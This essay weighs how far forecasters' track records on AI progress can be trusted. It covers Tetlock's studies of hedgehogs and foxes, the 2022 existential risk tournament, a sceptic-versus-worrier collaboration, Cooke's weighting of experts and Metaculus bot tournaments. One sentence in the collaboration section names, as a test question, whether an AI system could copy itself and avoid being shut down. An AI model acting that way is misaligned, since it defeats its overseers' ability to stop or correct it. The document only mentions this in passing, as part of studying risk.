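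Whether the company heads' errors count as small depends on how they are measured. Todd expected models to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and they came within three points of that in about thirteen months, roughly 20 to 30 percent of the time he forecast. His error was much larger than a typical company head's in years, but the two are closer as a proportion of the time forecast. Company heads mostly talk about the next year or two, while panelists often had to look further ahead, which gave them more room to be wrong by years.

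The heads also did not answer the panel's questions. Todd compared public statements they had chosen to make with the medians of people who had to answer whatever the institute asked. He did not list or score every statement, so "a little too fast" is a judgement from the examples he knows. The superforecasters and experts did answer the same questions, and their order varies. On programming tasks and on ForecastBench, the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts and were closer to the truth. They may have learned from 2025, since they raised their estimates more than the experts did over the following months.

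Todd has a stake in finding that nearly everybody's forecasts were too slow. In March 2025 he published an argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics said he had fallen for company hype. But he counts his own forecasts among the failures, including his 7 percent for a Millennium problem, and anyone can check the main figures.

All the outcomes come from one period of unusually fast progress. In such a period, people who habitually expect rapid progress will look accurate, and cautious people will underestimate it for the same reason each time, however many questions they answer. A similar exercise in 1992 would have favoured the doubters, because the 17 computer scientists in Michie's poll who had expected human-level AI by then were all wrong. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had already underestimated progress in 2021 and 2022, so the pattern is not limited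 to a single 18-month period, but language models were also improving rapidly in those years.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores come closest to a direct comparison between a committed group and a mixed panel. AI Digest's readers, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, forecast a score of 40 percent for the end of 2025. Months later, most of the panel expected less than 32 percent for the end of 2026. The two surveys may have differed on whose reported scores counted, and many of AI Digest's readers had just seen o3's result. Even so, the readers were right and the panel was very wrong, even though it had later information.

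The questions also favour benchmarks, because a published score settles a forecast without argument. Forecasters who expect rapid progress tend to do well on benchmarks. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that these forecasters earned their reputation by extending technical trends, and that their record on politics, economics and culture is worse. The AI Digest readers fit this pattern, since they expected three times as much public concern as there was. But on revenue, which is also not a benchmark, both they and the superforecasters guessed too low. Todd found that most forecasters had been right about output and jobs, where they had predicted little change.

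## Studies that measure both a forecaster's beliefs and accuracy

The panels in Todd's comparison grouped people by occupation, so they can't show whether a person's worldview made their forecasts worse. To test that, researchers have to measure each forecaster's beliefs or way of thinking, then score the same person's forecasts. The first large study to do this was not about AI.

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that many renowned experts discussing the Soviet Union flatly contradicted one another and that counterarguments had no effect on them. He began asking people who commented or advised on politics and economics to estimate the probability of events such as a peaceful end to apartheid or Quebec's secession from Canada. Over twenty years, 284 experts, who had worked in their specialities for more than 12 years on average, gave him 82,361 probabilities, according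 to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

A typical question, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, had three possible answers, and the expert gave a probability for each. That is probably why Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner count only about 28,000 predictions in their essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011).

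### How Tetlock scored the experts

Tetlock measured calibration separately from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score splits exactly into these parts:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − cₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(cₖ − b)²

Here n is the number of forecasts and b is the share of events that happened. Group k contains the nₖ events to which the forecaster gave probability pₖ, and a share cₖ of them happened. The first term depends only on the events. The middle term is the calibration error, which should be small, and the last is discrimination, which should be large.

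Suppose two forecasters both judge the same five of ten events likely. Four of those five happen, and so does one of the other five.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Careful | 80% for the likely five, 20% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Certain | 100% for the likely five, 0% for the rest | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

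The certain forecaster knew exactly as much as the careful one and did worse only by overstating it.

Tetlock represented random guessing with an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance. The average expert did only slightly better than the chimpanzee, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all the human forecasters. The experts did better than undergraduates, but LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, reports that they did about as well as "dilettantes", professionals forecasting outside their own subject. Experts were also more inclined than dilettantes to expect rare events and change.

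### Hedgehogs and foxes

Some experts were consistently better than others. Tetlock found that qualifications and access to classified information made little difference, and that how the experts thought mattered more. He used a questionnaire about how people liked to reason to place each expert on a scale from hedgehog to fox. The terms come from a line of ancient Greek verse, taken up by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in which the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Experts at the hedgehog end applied one idea to many subjects, kept their analysis simple, and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Those at the fox end drew on many sources and were readier to say "maybe". When explaining their forecasts, hedgehogs more often wrote "moreover" and foxes more often wrote "however".

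Random guessing would have beaten the hedgehogs soundly. Foxes beat random guessing, and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes were ahead on both calibration and discrimination. Unlike the certain forecaster in the table, hedgehogs were therefore also worse at telling which events would happen. Their main fault was to expect more change than occurred. Luu's explanation for the futurists' failure, that they applied one or two big ideas to everything, closely resembles Tetlock's finding about hedgehogs, but Tetlock scored people with and without big ideas on the same questions.

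Accounts of the book differ slightly on how politics affected accuracy. A press article quoted by ayjay (2010) reported that liberals, moderates and conservatives were equally ineffective, whereas LeCompte reports that moderates consistently beat extremists, whether the scale ran from left to right or from optimist to pessimist. Most likely, accuracy depended on how extreme people's views were, not on which side they took. Extreme views seriously hurt hedgehogs' accuracy but slightly improved foxes'.

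The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field. They seem to have used their knowledge to argue better for what they already believed, and a view applied further into the future had more time to go wrong. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs on both short- and long-range forecasts. Tetlock also found that people who did well on short-term questions tended to do well on longer ones, so early results may help in judging long-range AI forecasters.

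In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock as writing that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues "far from the limelight". Fame may not have caused this, because journalists prefer decisive guests and may pick people who were already overconfident. The finding still suggests that the best-known AI forecasts come from a poor sample of forecasters.

### Why hedgehogs did not learn from their misses

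Tetlock also tested how much experts changed their minds. Before an event, he asked them how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem then determines how much their confidence in their own view should rise or fall once they know the outcome.

| | Share of the required change made after a miss | Share made after a hit |
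|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

Suppose an expert's confidence should fall ten percentage points after a wrong prediction and rise ten after a later correct one, returning to where it started. A fox's confidence falls 5.9 points and rises 6, so it ends almost unchanged. A hedgehog's falls 1.9 and rises 8, leaving it about six points higher after one wrong prediction and one right one. Over a career, a forecaster like that could grow steadily more confident while doing no better than chance. In some cases, hedgehogs became more confident immediately after being wrong.

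Experts whose forecasts failed usually had a reason for not changing their beliefs. Tetlock catalogued seven, including that the forecast was right but the timing wrong, that the predicted event had nearly happened, and that an unlikely shock had intervened. Kurzweil's category of "essentially correct" predictions relies on the first of these. Such excuses are sometimes valid, so Tetlock checked whether accepting them would make the hedgehogs as accurate as the foxes. Giving partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but closed it only when the credit was implausibly generous. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions did not close it.

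Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, an exercise that companies use to loosen rigid thinking. Each imagined future then seemed more likely to them, and the probabilities they gave to alternatives that could not all happen added up to well over 100 percent. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the foxes became less accurate, while the hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not suit them and their accuracy stayed the same. More detail made the effect stronger. Readers of a month-by-month story about AI could make the same mistake, even if its writers consider many of the details unlikely, as the writers of *AI 2027* do.

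### Objections and later tests

Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimpanzee, which stood for random guessing. Tetlock had left out what he called "dumb questions", whose answers every expert knows, and Caplan argued that expertise would show most clearly on those. He also pointed out that the chimpanzee chose from a short list of sensible answers. Without one, it would have had almost no chance of naming the next Treasury secretary. Caplan's argument weakens the popular conclusion that experts know almost nothing, but it affects the comparison of hedgehogs with foxes much less, since both groups answered the same questions.

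The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on different grounds, arguing that they understand causes, so their strength is predicting what will follow if a government adopts some policy, whereas Tetlock had asked them simply what would happen. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that this deserves a test but is very hard to test, because a forecaster whose prediction fails can always say that the policy was not quite the one intended. Musk left himself similar room by making his self-driving forecasts subject to regulators. Gardner and Tetlock also doubted Cochrane's defence because they knew of almost no evidence that experts predict policies any better than they predict the consequences, and because people tend to get worse at judging probabilities as conditions are added.

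They gave more weight to another defence, that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the surprising forecasts that come true. Eric Schmidt, for example, was right about mathematics but wrong about programmers. Such successes come with many false alarms. Whether they justify the false alarms depends on what the forecast is for, since someone guarding against a disaster may accept ten false alarms for one timely warning. Tetlock found that no reasonable amount of extra credit for bold forecasts that came true made up for the hedgehogs' misses, but he could calculate this only for accuracy.

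The best later evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the American intelligence services ran from 2011. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of these volunteers made about 199 events over two years. The most accurate forecasters were more open-minded thinkers, which broadly supports Tetlock's finding about foxes. They also scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, and spent longer deliberating and updating their forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that intelligence helped but "didn't steal the show", and that training in probability and working in teams also helped.

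The study is a partial replication, because open-mindedness is not quite the same trait as being a fox and these volunteers were cleverer and better informed than the general population. It also changed the gloomy conclusion many people had drawn from the book. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that the newer data suggest forecasting talent can be found and developed.

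In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Specialist knowledge can therefore help with long-range forecasts, at least on some subjects, but the study covered world politics and doesn't show whether AI is one of them.

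### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to AI, along with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. From June to October, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. The tournament report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of posts from the institute, reverses the two numbers. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and revised their answers. The institute paid bonuses for arguments that helped others and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

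Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the distant future. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The gap was widest for AI. But many of the tournament's 172 questions were about the next few years, and by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of them. Four of the scored outcomes concerned what AI could do.

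| AI outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

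Both groups' forecasts were too low, the superforecasters' by much more. The experts scored better on the logarithmic score by an average of 1.5 bits per question. On the olympiad question, the experts gave about the same probability as Christiano had the year before, 8 percent, while the superforecasters gave about 2 percent, compared with Yudkowsky's 16 percent. All 169 participants answered before ChatGPT was released.

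On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide removed directly from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. This is consistent with people who work on a technology tending to expect a lot of it whatever the evidence, though the AI and climate experts were different people, and the AI experts may also have known more.

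The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that differences in accuracy between groups of participants nearly cancelled out over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to rule out chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a score that only about 3 percent of participants would fall below.

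Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue, did better than typical individuals in either group. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of biological weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. Strong views are of little use on such questions, and a person who expects upheaval will lose points on most of them.

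### What the missing correlation can show

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 near-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including AI. Every correlation was close to zero.

This does rule out a strong link between worry and general forecasting skill. With 169 people, chance will usually produce a correlation between −0.15 and +0.15, so if the most worried participants had been clearly better or worse forecasters, the effect should have been visible. Neither camp can therefore dismiss its opponents as bad at forecasting.

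It says much less about AI, because only a few of the 38 questions were about it. A person who foresaw rapid progress in AI but also expected cheap green hydrogen would have ended up with an average score. Scoring the AI questions alone would not solve the problem, since a score based on so few questions is mostly luck, and luck dilutes any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score)

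Reliability runs from 0 for pure luck to 1 for a perfect measure of skill. Suppose, generously, that all 38 questions have a reliability of 0.5. By the standard formula for shortening a test, four of them would have a reliability of about 0.1. A true correlation of 0.4, which is strong by the standards of this research, would then appear as about 0.12 and be indistinguishable from zero. In practice the four questions would be even less reliable, because all four outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models improved. A person who was right about that was likely to be right on all four, so the fourth success would add little information beyond the first.

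Belief in AI risk and forecasting accuracy would probably be uncorrelated even with many more questions. The tournament report found that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 short-range indicators. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If two people make nearly the same forecasts for the next three years, their accuracy over those years can't show which of them is right about 2100.

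Karger and colleagues suspect that the same pattern arises because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which fits this explanation. But someone with good reasons to think that AI will be safe until it is much more capable, and dangerous after that, would also make moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

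The institute found that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. It had hoped that this skill might be an early sign of reliability on questions that nobody can check for decades. But the result is hard to interpret because most participants gave low estimates, and people who assume that others think as they do will predict others' answers better if they hold the majority view.

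About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been the most interested in the subject, so the tournament's experts were partly a self-selected group of people already concerned about it.

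### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Four months of discussion in the XPT changed few minds, despite payments for persuading people. This was surprising because earlier work by Tetlock and others, cited by Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, found that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised. Several XPT participants blamed the format. They exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. One recorded spending about ninety minutes on a single initial forecast.

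The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration of the kind Tetlock had proposed for rival schools of thought. Its 22 participants disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks they read, argued in writing and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

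From the start to the end, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The discussion caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

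In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute examined several explanations for the remaining gap between the two sides. It found moderate evidence that neither ignorance nor lack of effort explained it, since each side had worked hard and could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried, while the concerned group would worry somewhat less if years passed without one. By the participants' own estimates, resolving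 this question would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Ordinary measures of AI progress and its economic effects, which most dated forecasts are about, made weak cruxes.

The two sides' very long-term forecasts were closer than their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But their median dates for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future were centuries apart, at 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics in this study therefore still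 expected AI to have large effects, and many of them considered their own estimates alarmingly high.

The two groups had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in arguments with many logical steps. Each starting point leads to many forecasts, though neither is itself a forecast about any particular year.

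The sceptics' assumption that little will change has a mixed record. The no-change rule, which is based on the same assumption, beat most people in the XPT. But the assumption probably also helps explain why superforecasters in that tournament gave only a 9.7 percent probability to the AI progress that followed. If most of the questions had been about AI, the same assumption would have led to a much worse score.

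### Style, ideology and belief about AI

The results of these studies are compatible because the studies measured different things. Thinking style is how a person reasons, ideology is their political position, and a belief about AI is a single opinion that people of any thinking style or ideology can hold.

| Measure | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking style, from hedgehog to fox | Tetlock's experts | foxes more accurate |
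| Open-mindedness | Mellers and colleagues | open-minded people more accurate |
| Political ideology | Tetlock's experts | no difference by side, but extreme views hurt hedgehogs |
| Belief about catastrophic risk from AI | XPT | almost no correlation with accuracy over 38 questions |
| Expected date of high-level machine intelligence | AI Digest survey | no significant difference on five benchmarks |

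The last row gives figures for the comparison within the AI Digest survey. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged a score of −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. The gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39 percent of the time. The date by which someone expects machine intelligence is also a poor measure of what they expect next year. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, thinks it is decades away because he doubts that doing well on benchmarks brings it much closer. He could expect the same benchmark scores as Lifland, who thought it might come around 2031, and be equally accurate.

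The survey also gives a rough check on overconfidence, the fault that Tetlock found in hedgehogs. For each of seven forecasts, between 111 and 149 people gave a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. On average, the ranges contained it 77 percent of the time, but only 58 percent of the time for AI companies' revenue. Most of these people held a strong view of AI, but they were far less overconfident than the experts in Tetlock's study who kept saying "certain" and "impossible". The people who gave ranges may have been more careful than those who didn't.

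A strong belief about AI doesn't make someone a hedgehog. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superhuman AI soon, but they have moved their dates in both directions as evidence came in, as foxes do. Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999. He may turn out to be right, but he would still be a hedgehog, because he has held to one idea through many misses.

Part of the foxes' advantage may not carry over to AI. They did better in Tetlock's study partly because they expected less change, and governments and borders mostly stayed as they were. Scores on AI benchmarks have usually changed rapidly since 2021, so forecasters who lean towards the status quo do worse on them. Foxes' willingness to revise a view after a wrong prediction should help on any subject, but none of these studies tested it on AI forecasters. The institute lists as an open question whether people who trust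 long theoretical arguments about AI forecast better or worse than people who don't.

Most of the 22 participants' questions, and the next batch from the XPT, resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does, the experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters, and if he doesn't, they will lose 0.1 bits.

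## How much weight a track record can bear

The questions most likely to separate AI sceptics from people who fear AI will not be settled until 2030, but governments and investors have to plan before then. They can weigh all forecasters equally, or give more weight to those who have been right before. They can also keep using forecasts from someone who usually predicts events too early, but assume later dates.

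### Equal weights and the median

The 2022 tournament gives the best evidence for counting everyone equally. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. If scores follow a bell curve, the median forecast was more accurate than about 84% of participants. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so choosing the right group would have improved accuracy less than a fifth as much as taking the median of everyone.

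The median does well because some people guess too high and others too low, and because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. If five people put the chance of an event at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 95 percent, the average is 26 percent but the median is 10, and would still be 10 if the last person had said 50. But the median can't correct an error that most people share. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI in that tournament, so the median of all their forecasts was an underestimate too.

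Averaging the ends of forecasters' ranges can produce a range that none of them thinks likely. Suppose one forecaster is 90 percent sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2027 and 2029, and another is equally sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2055. Averaging the ends gives 2036 to 2042, when both think it very unlikely to arrive. Averaging the probabilities they give to each year keeps both possibilities open. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging the ends a common and "rather severe mistake". In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their best guesses averaged 533. The true number was 200, and the middle of their combined probability distribution was close to that.

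### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way of weighting experts by performance is the "classical model", which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets. The analyst starts by asking the experts seed questions, whose answers the experts do not know but the analyst knows or will soon find out. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how the method works.

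For each seed question, every expert gives a low value, a best guess and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one. The best guess should be equally likely to be too high or too low. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert will therefore see 5 percent of the answers fall below the range, 45 percent in its lower part, 45 percent in its upper part and 5 percent above it. The analyst measures how far the expert's actual shares differ from these:

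D = 2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the analyst gets from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows the results for three experts who each answered ten seed questions.

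| Expert | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

C is clearly overconfident, but the difference between A's and B's scores means little. In Hanea and Nane's version of the example, A and B give identical ranges, and B's best guess is exactly right on four questions. B scores worse only because the method counts an exact hit in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring small differences among scores above that.

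An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also computes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst weights each expert by the product of the two scores, and can give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Cooke and colleagues tested performance weighting on 49 studies with 530 experts, about three quarters of whom failed the 0.05 standard for calibration. They weighted the experts by their answers to 80 percent of each study's seed questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, mainly because they gave narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

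The gain was smaller for best guesses. Averaging the experts' best guesses produced errors 46 percent larger than combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 65 percent larger than combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions. Equal weights gave errors only about 13 percent larger than performance weights, and that comparison favours performance weights because it used the same questions that were used to set the weights. Hanea and Nane also say that equal weights often do well for central estimates. Cooke was testing his own method, but he published the data.

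Weighting experts by performance makes sense only if some are reliably better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which mixes the answers of good and bad forecasters. Performance varied far more among experts in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, although luck alone might explain the differences in about one panel in five.

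Even when experts differ in skill, a short track record may not show who is better. In one study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions to set the experts' weights. Eight experts received weight under at least one choice, and for seven of them, their weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions the analysts left out.

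Nobody has enough of the right data to apply the method properly to well-known AI forecasters. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions. They also recommend that these have the same format as the question of interest, because a couple of studies found that people who were good at one kind of estimate tended to be worse at another. AI Digest's readers gave ranges on only seven questions, and Musk, Marcus and Kurzweil usually gave no ranges.

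A simpler compromise is to use past performance to choose a small group and then weight its members equally. Metaculus tried this with forecasting bots in a tournament in early 2026. It ranked 173 bots on about 200 questions, then compared teams of the best ones with ten professional human forecasters on 99 other questions. A negative score meant the bots did worse than the humans, and each point meant a difference of roughly 1 percent in the probability given to the actual outcome. The top bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding more than ten lowered the score.

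*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a larger effect in the summer tournament, where the ten best bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Equal weighting worked in the 2022 tournament because most participants were skilled, but it works badly when most forecasters are weak.

### Telling two forecasters apart

Choosing people by their record requires enough questions to tell skill from luck. Suppose one forecaster's average Brier score is 0.05 better than another's. The gap varies a lot from question to question. If one says 80 percent and the other 60, for example, the bolder forecaster does better by 0.12 if the event happens and worse by 0.28 if it doesn't. Assume that the standard deviation of these differences is 0.3. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.3 ÷ √n after n independent questions, and the gap equals two standard errors when:

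n = (2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05)² = 144

Even then, they would miss a true difference of 0.05 about half the time because of luck. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the two forecasters would have to answer about 290 questions. Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed.

Few AI forecasters have a long track record. Luu graded Steve Yegge on nine predictions, and Bryan Caplan had 23 settled bets. Only 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved by mid-2025, enough to detect a gap of about 0.10. Kurzweil made 147 forecasts for 2009, but he gave no probabilities, and most of the forecasts were not independent of one another.

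Large differences in forecasting skill can be detected with fewer questions than small ones. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters beat Metaculus' bot team by 20 points over 93 questions, far more than chance could explain. In spring 2026, the humans led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, but the true gap could have been anywhere from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Metaculus would have needed about 830 questions to distinguish a 1.25-point lead from zero.

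### One surprising success

A single question can still be informative if the forecasters disagreed about it. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. AI did reach that level by then, so the evidence favours the experts by 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. Someone who had considered both groups equally reliable on AI should now favour the experts by that ratio, while someone who had favoured the superforecasters by 4 to 1 should now consider the groups about equal.

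If AI had not reached that level, the evidence would have favoured the superforecasters by 97.7 ÷ 91.4, or 1.07 to 1. About 20 such non-events would offset the evidence from one success.

The ratios for the tournament's other three AI questions were 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2, again in the experts' favour. Multiplying all four gives about 65 to 1, which would be very strong evidence if the questions were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If that alone had decided every outcome, the four results would count as a single piece of evidence, with a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 based on the two groups' average probabilities. The right figure lies between these and is probably nearer 2.5 to 1.

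Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would show only that the experts judged AI progress better than the superforecasters did, since both groups had thought a gold medal very unlikely.

### Twenty people who agree

People can also be too similar to count separately. When n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent people would:

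effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty people with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9, independent forecasters. Adding more people barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 2 (1 divided by the correlation). If the correlation were 0.1, the same 20 people would count as 6.9.

Nobody has measured r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AI forecasters. Cooke and colleagues cite research on engineering and scientific panels in which very few experts showed large correlations between their errors. Correlations are probably higher among people who forecast AI, because a mistake about the general speed of progress affects nearly every answer. At a correlation of 0.5, the 18 like-minded futurists in the old MIRI collection would count as 1.9 independent forecasters, and 20 would count as almost the same number.

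The formula also applies to related questions. If the four AI questions in the tournament had a correlation of 0.8, they would count as about 1.2 independent questions.

These figures assume that the group's shared error could go in either direction. When a group formed because its members expected AI to arrive soon, their average may be consistently too early. If so, adding members would make people more confident in a wrong date. A forecaster with a comparable record who disagrees with the group adds more information than another member would.

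### Correcting a company head's "six months"

A reader can still use a biased forecaster if the size of the bias is known. For probabilities, statisticians often fit a correction to past forecasts:

ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and p′ is the corrected one. A value of b below 1 moves every forecast towards 50 percent, and the value of a raises or lowers all of them. If someone's 90 percent forecasts come true only 75 percent of the time, setting b to 0.5 and a to 0 corrects them. Builders of AI forecasting programs use this kind of correction, and in one test it lowered the programs' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by about 0.016. That gain is small, and fitting a and b requires a large set of resolved forecasts.

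The equivalent for dates is to multiply the predicted wait by a delay factor. Under Todd's rule for company heads, the factor is between 1 and 3, so "six months" means six to 18 months. A reader who needs one number could multiply by the square root of 3, about 1.7, and expect the event in about ten months.

The same factor may not hold for claims about AGI in two or five years, which cover longer periods. If a company head overestimates how fast models improve, the error grows with the length of the forecast, as it did for Kurzweil. But if the models arrive on time and customers take up to a year to adopt them, the delay stays about the same however long the forecast is.

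| Stated wait | If the delay grows with the wait | If the delay is at most a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 6 to 18 months |
| 2 years | 2 to 6 years | 2 to 3 years |
| 5 years | 5 to 15 years | 5 to 6 years |

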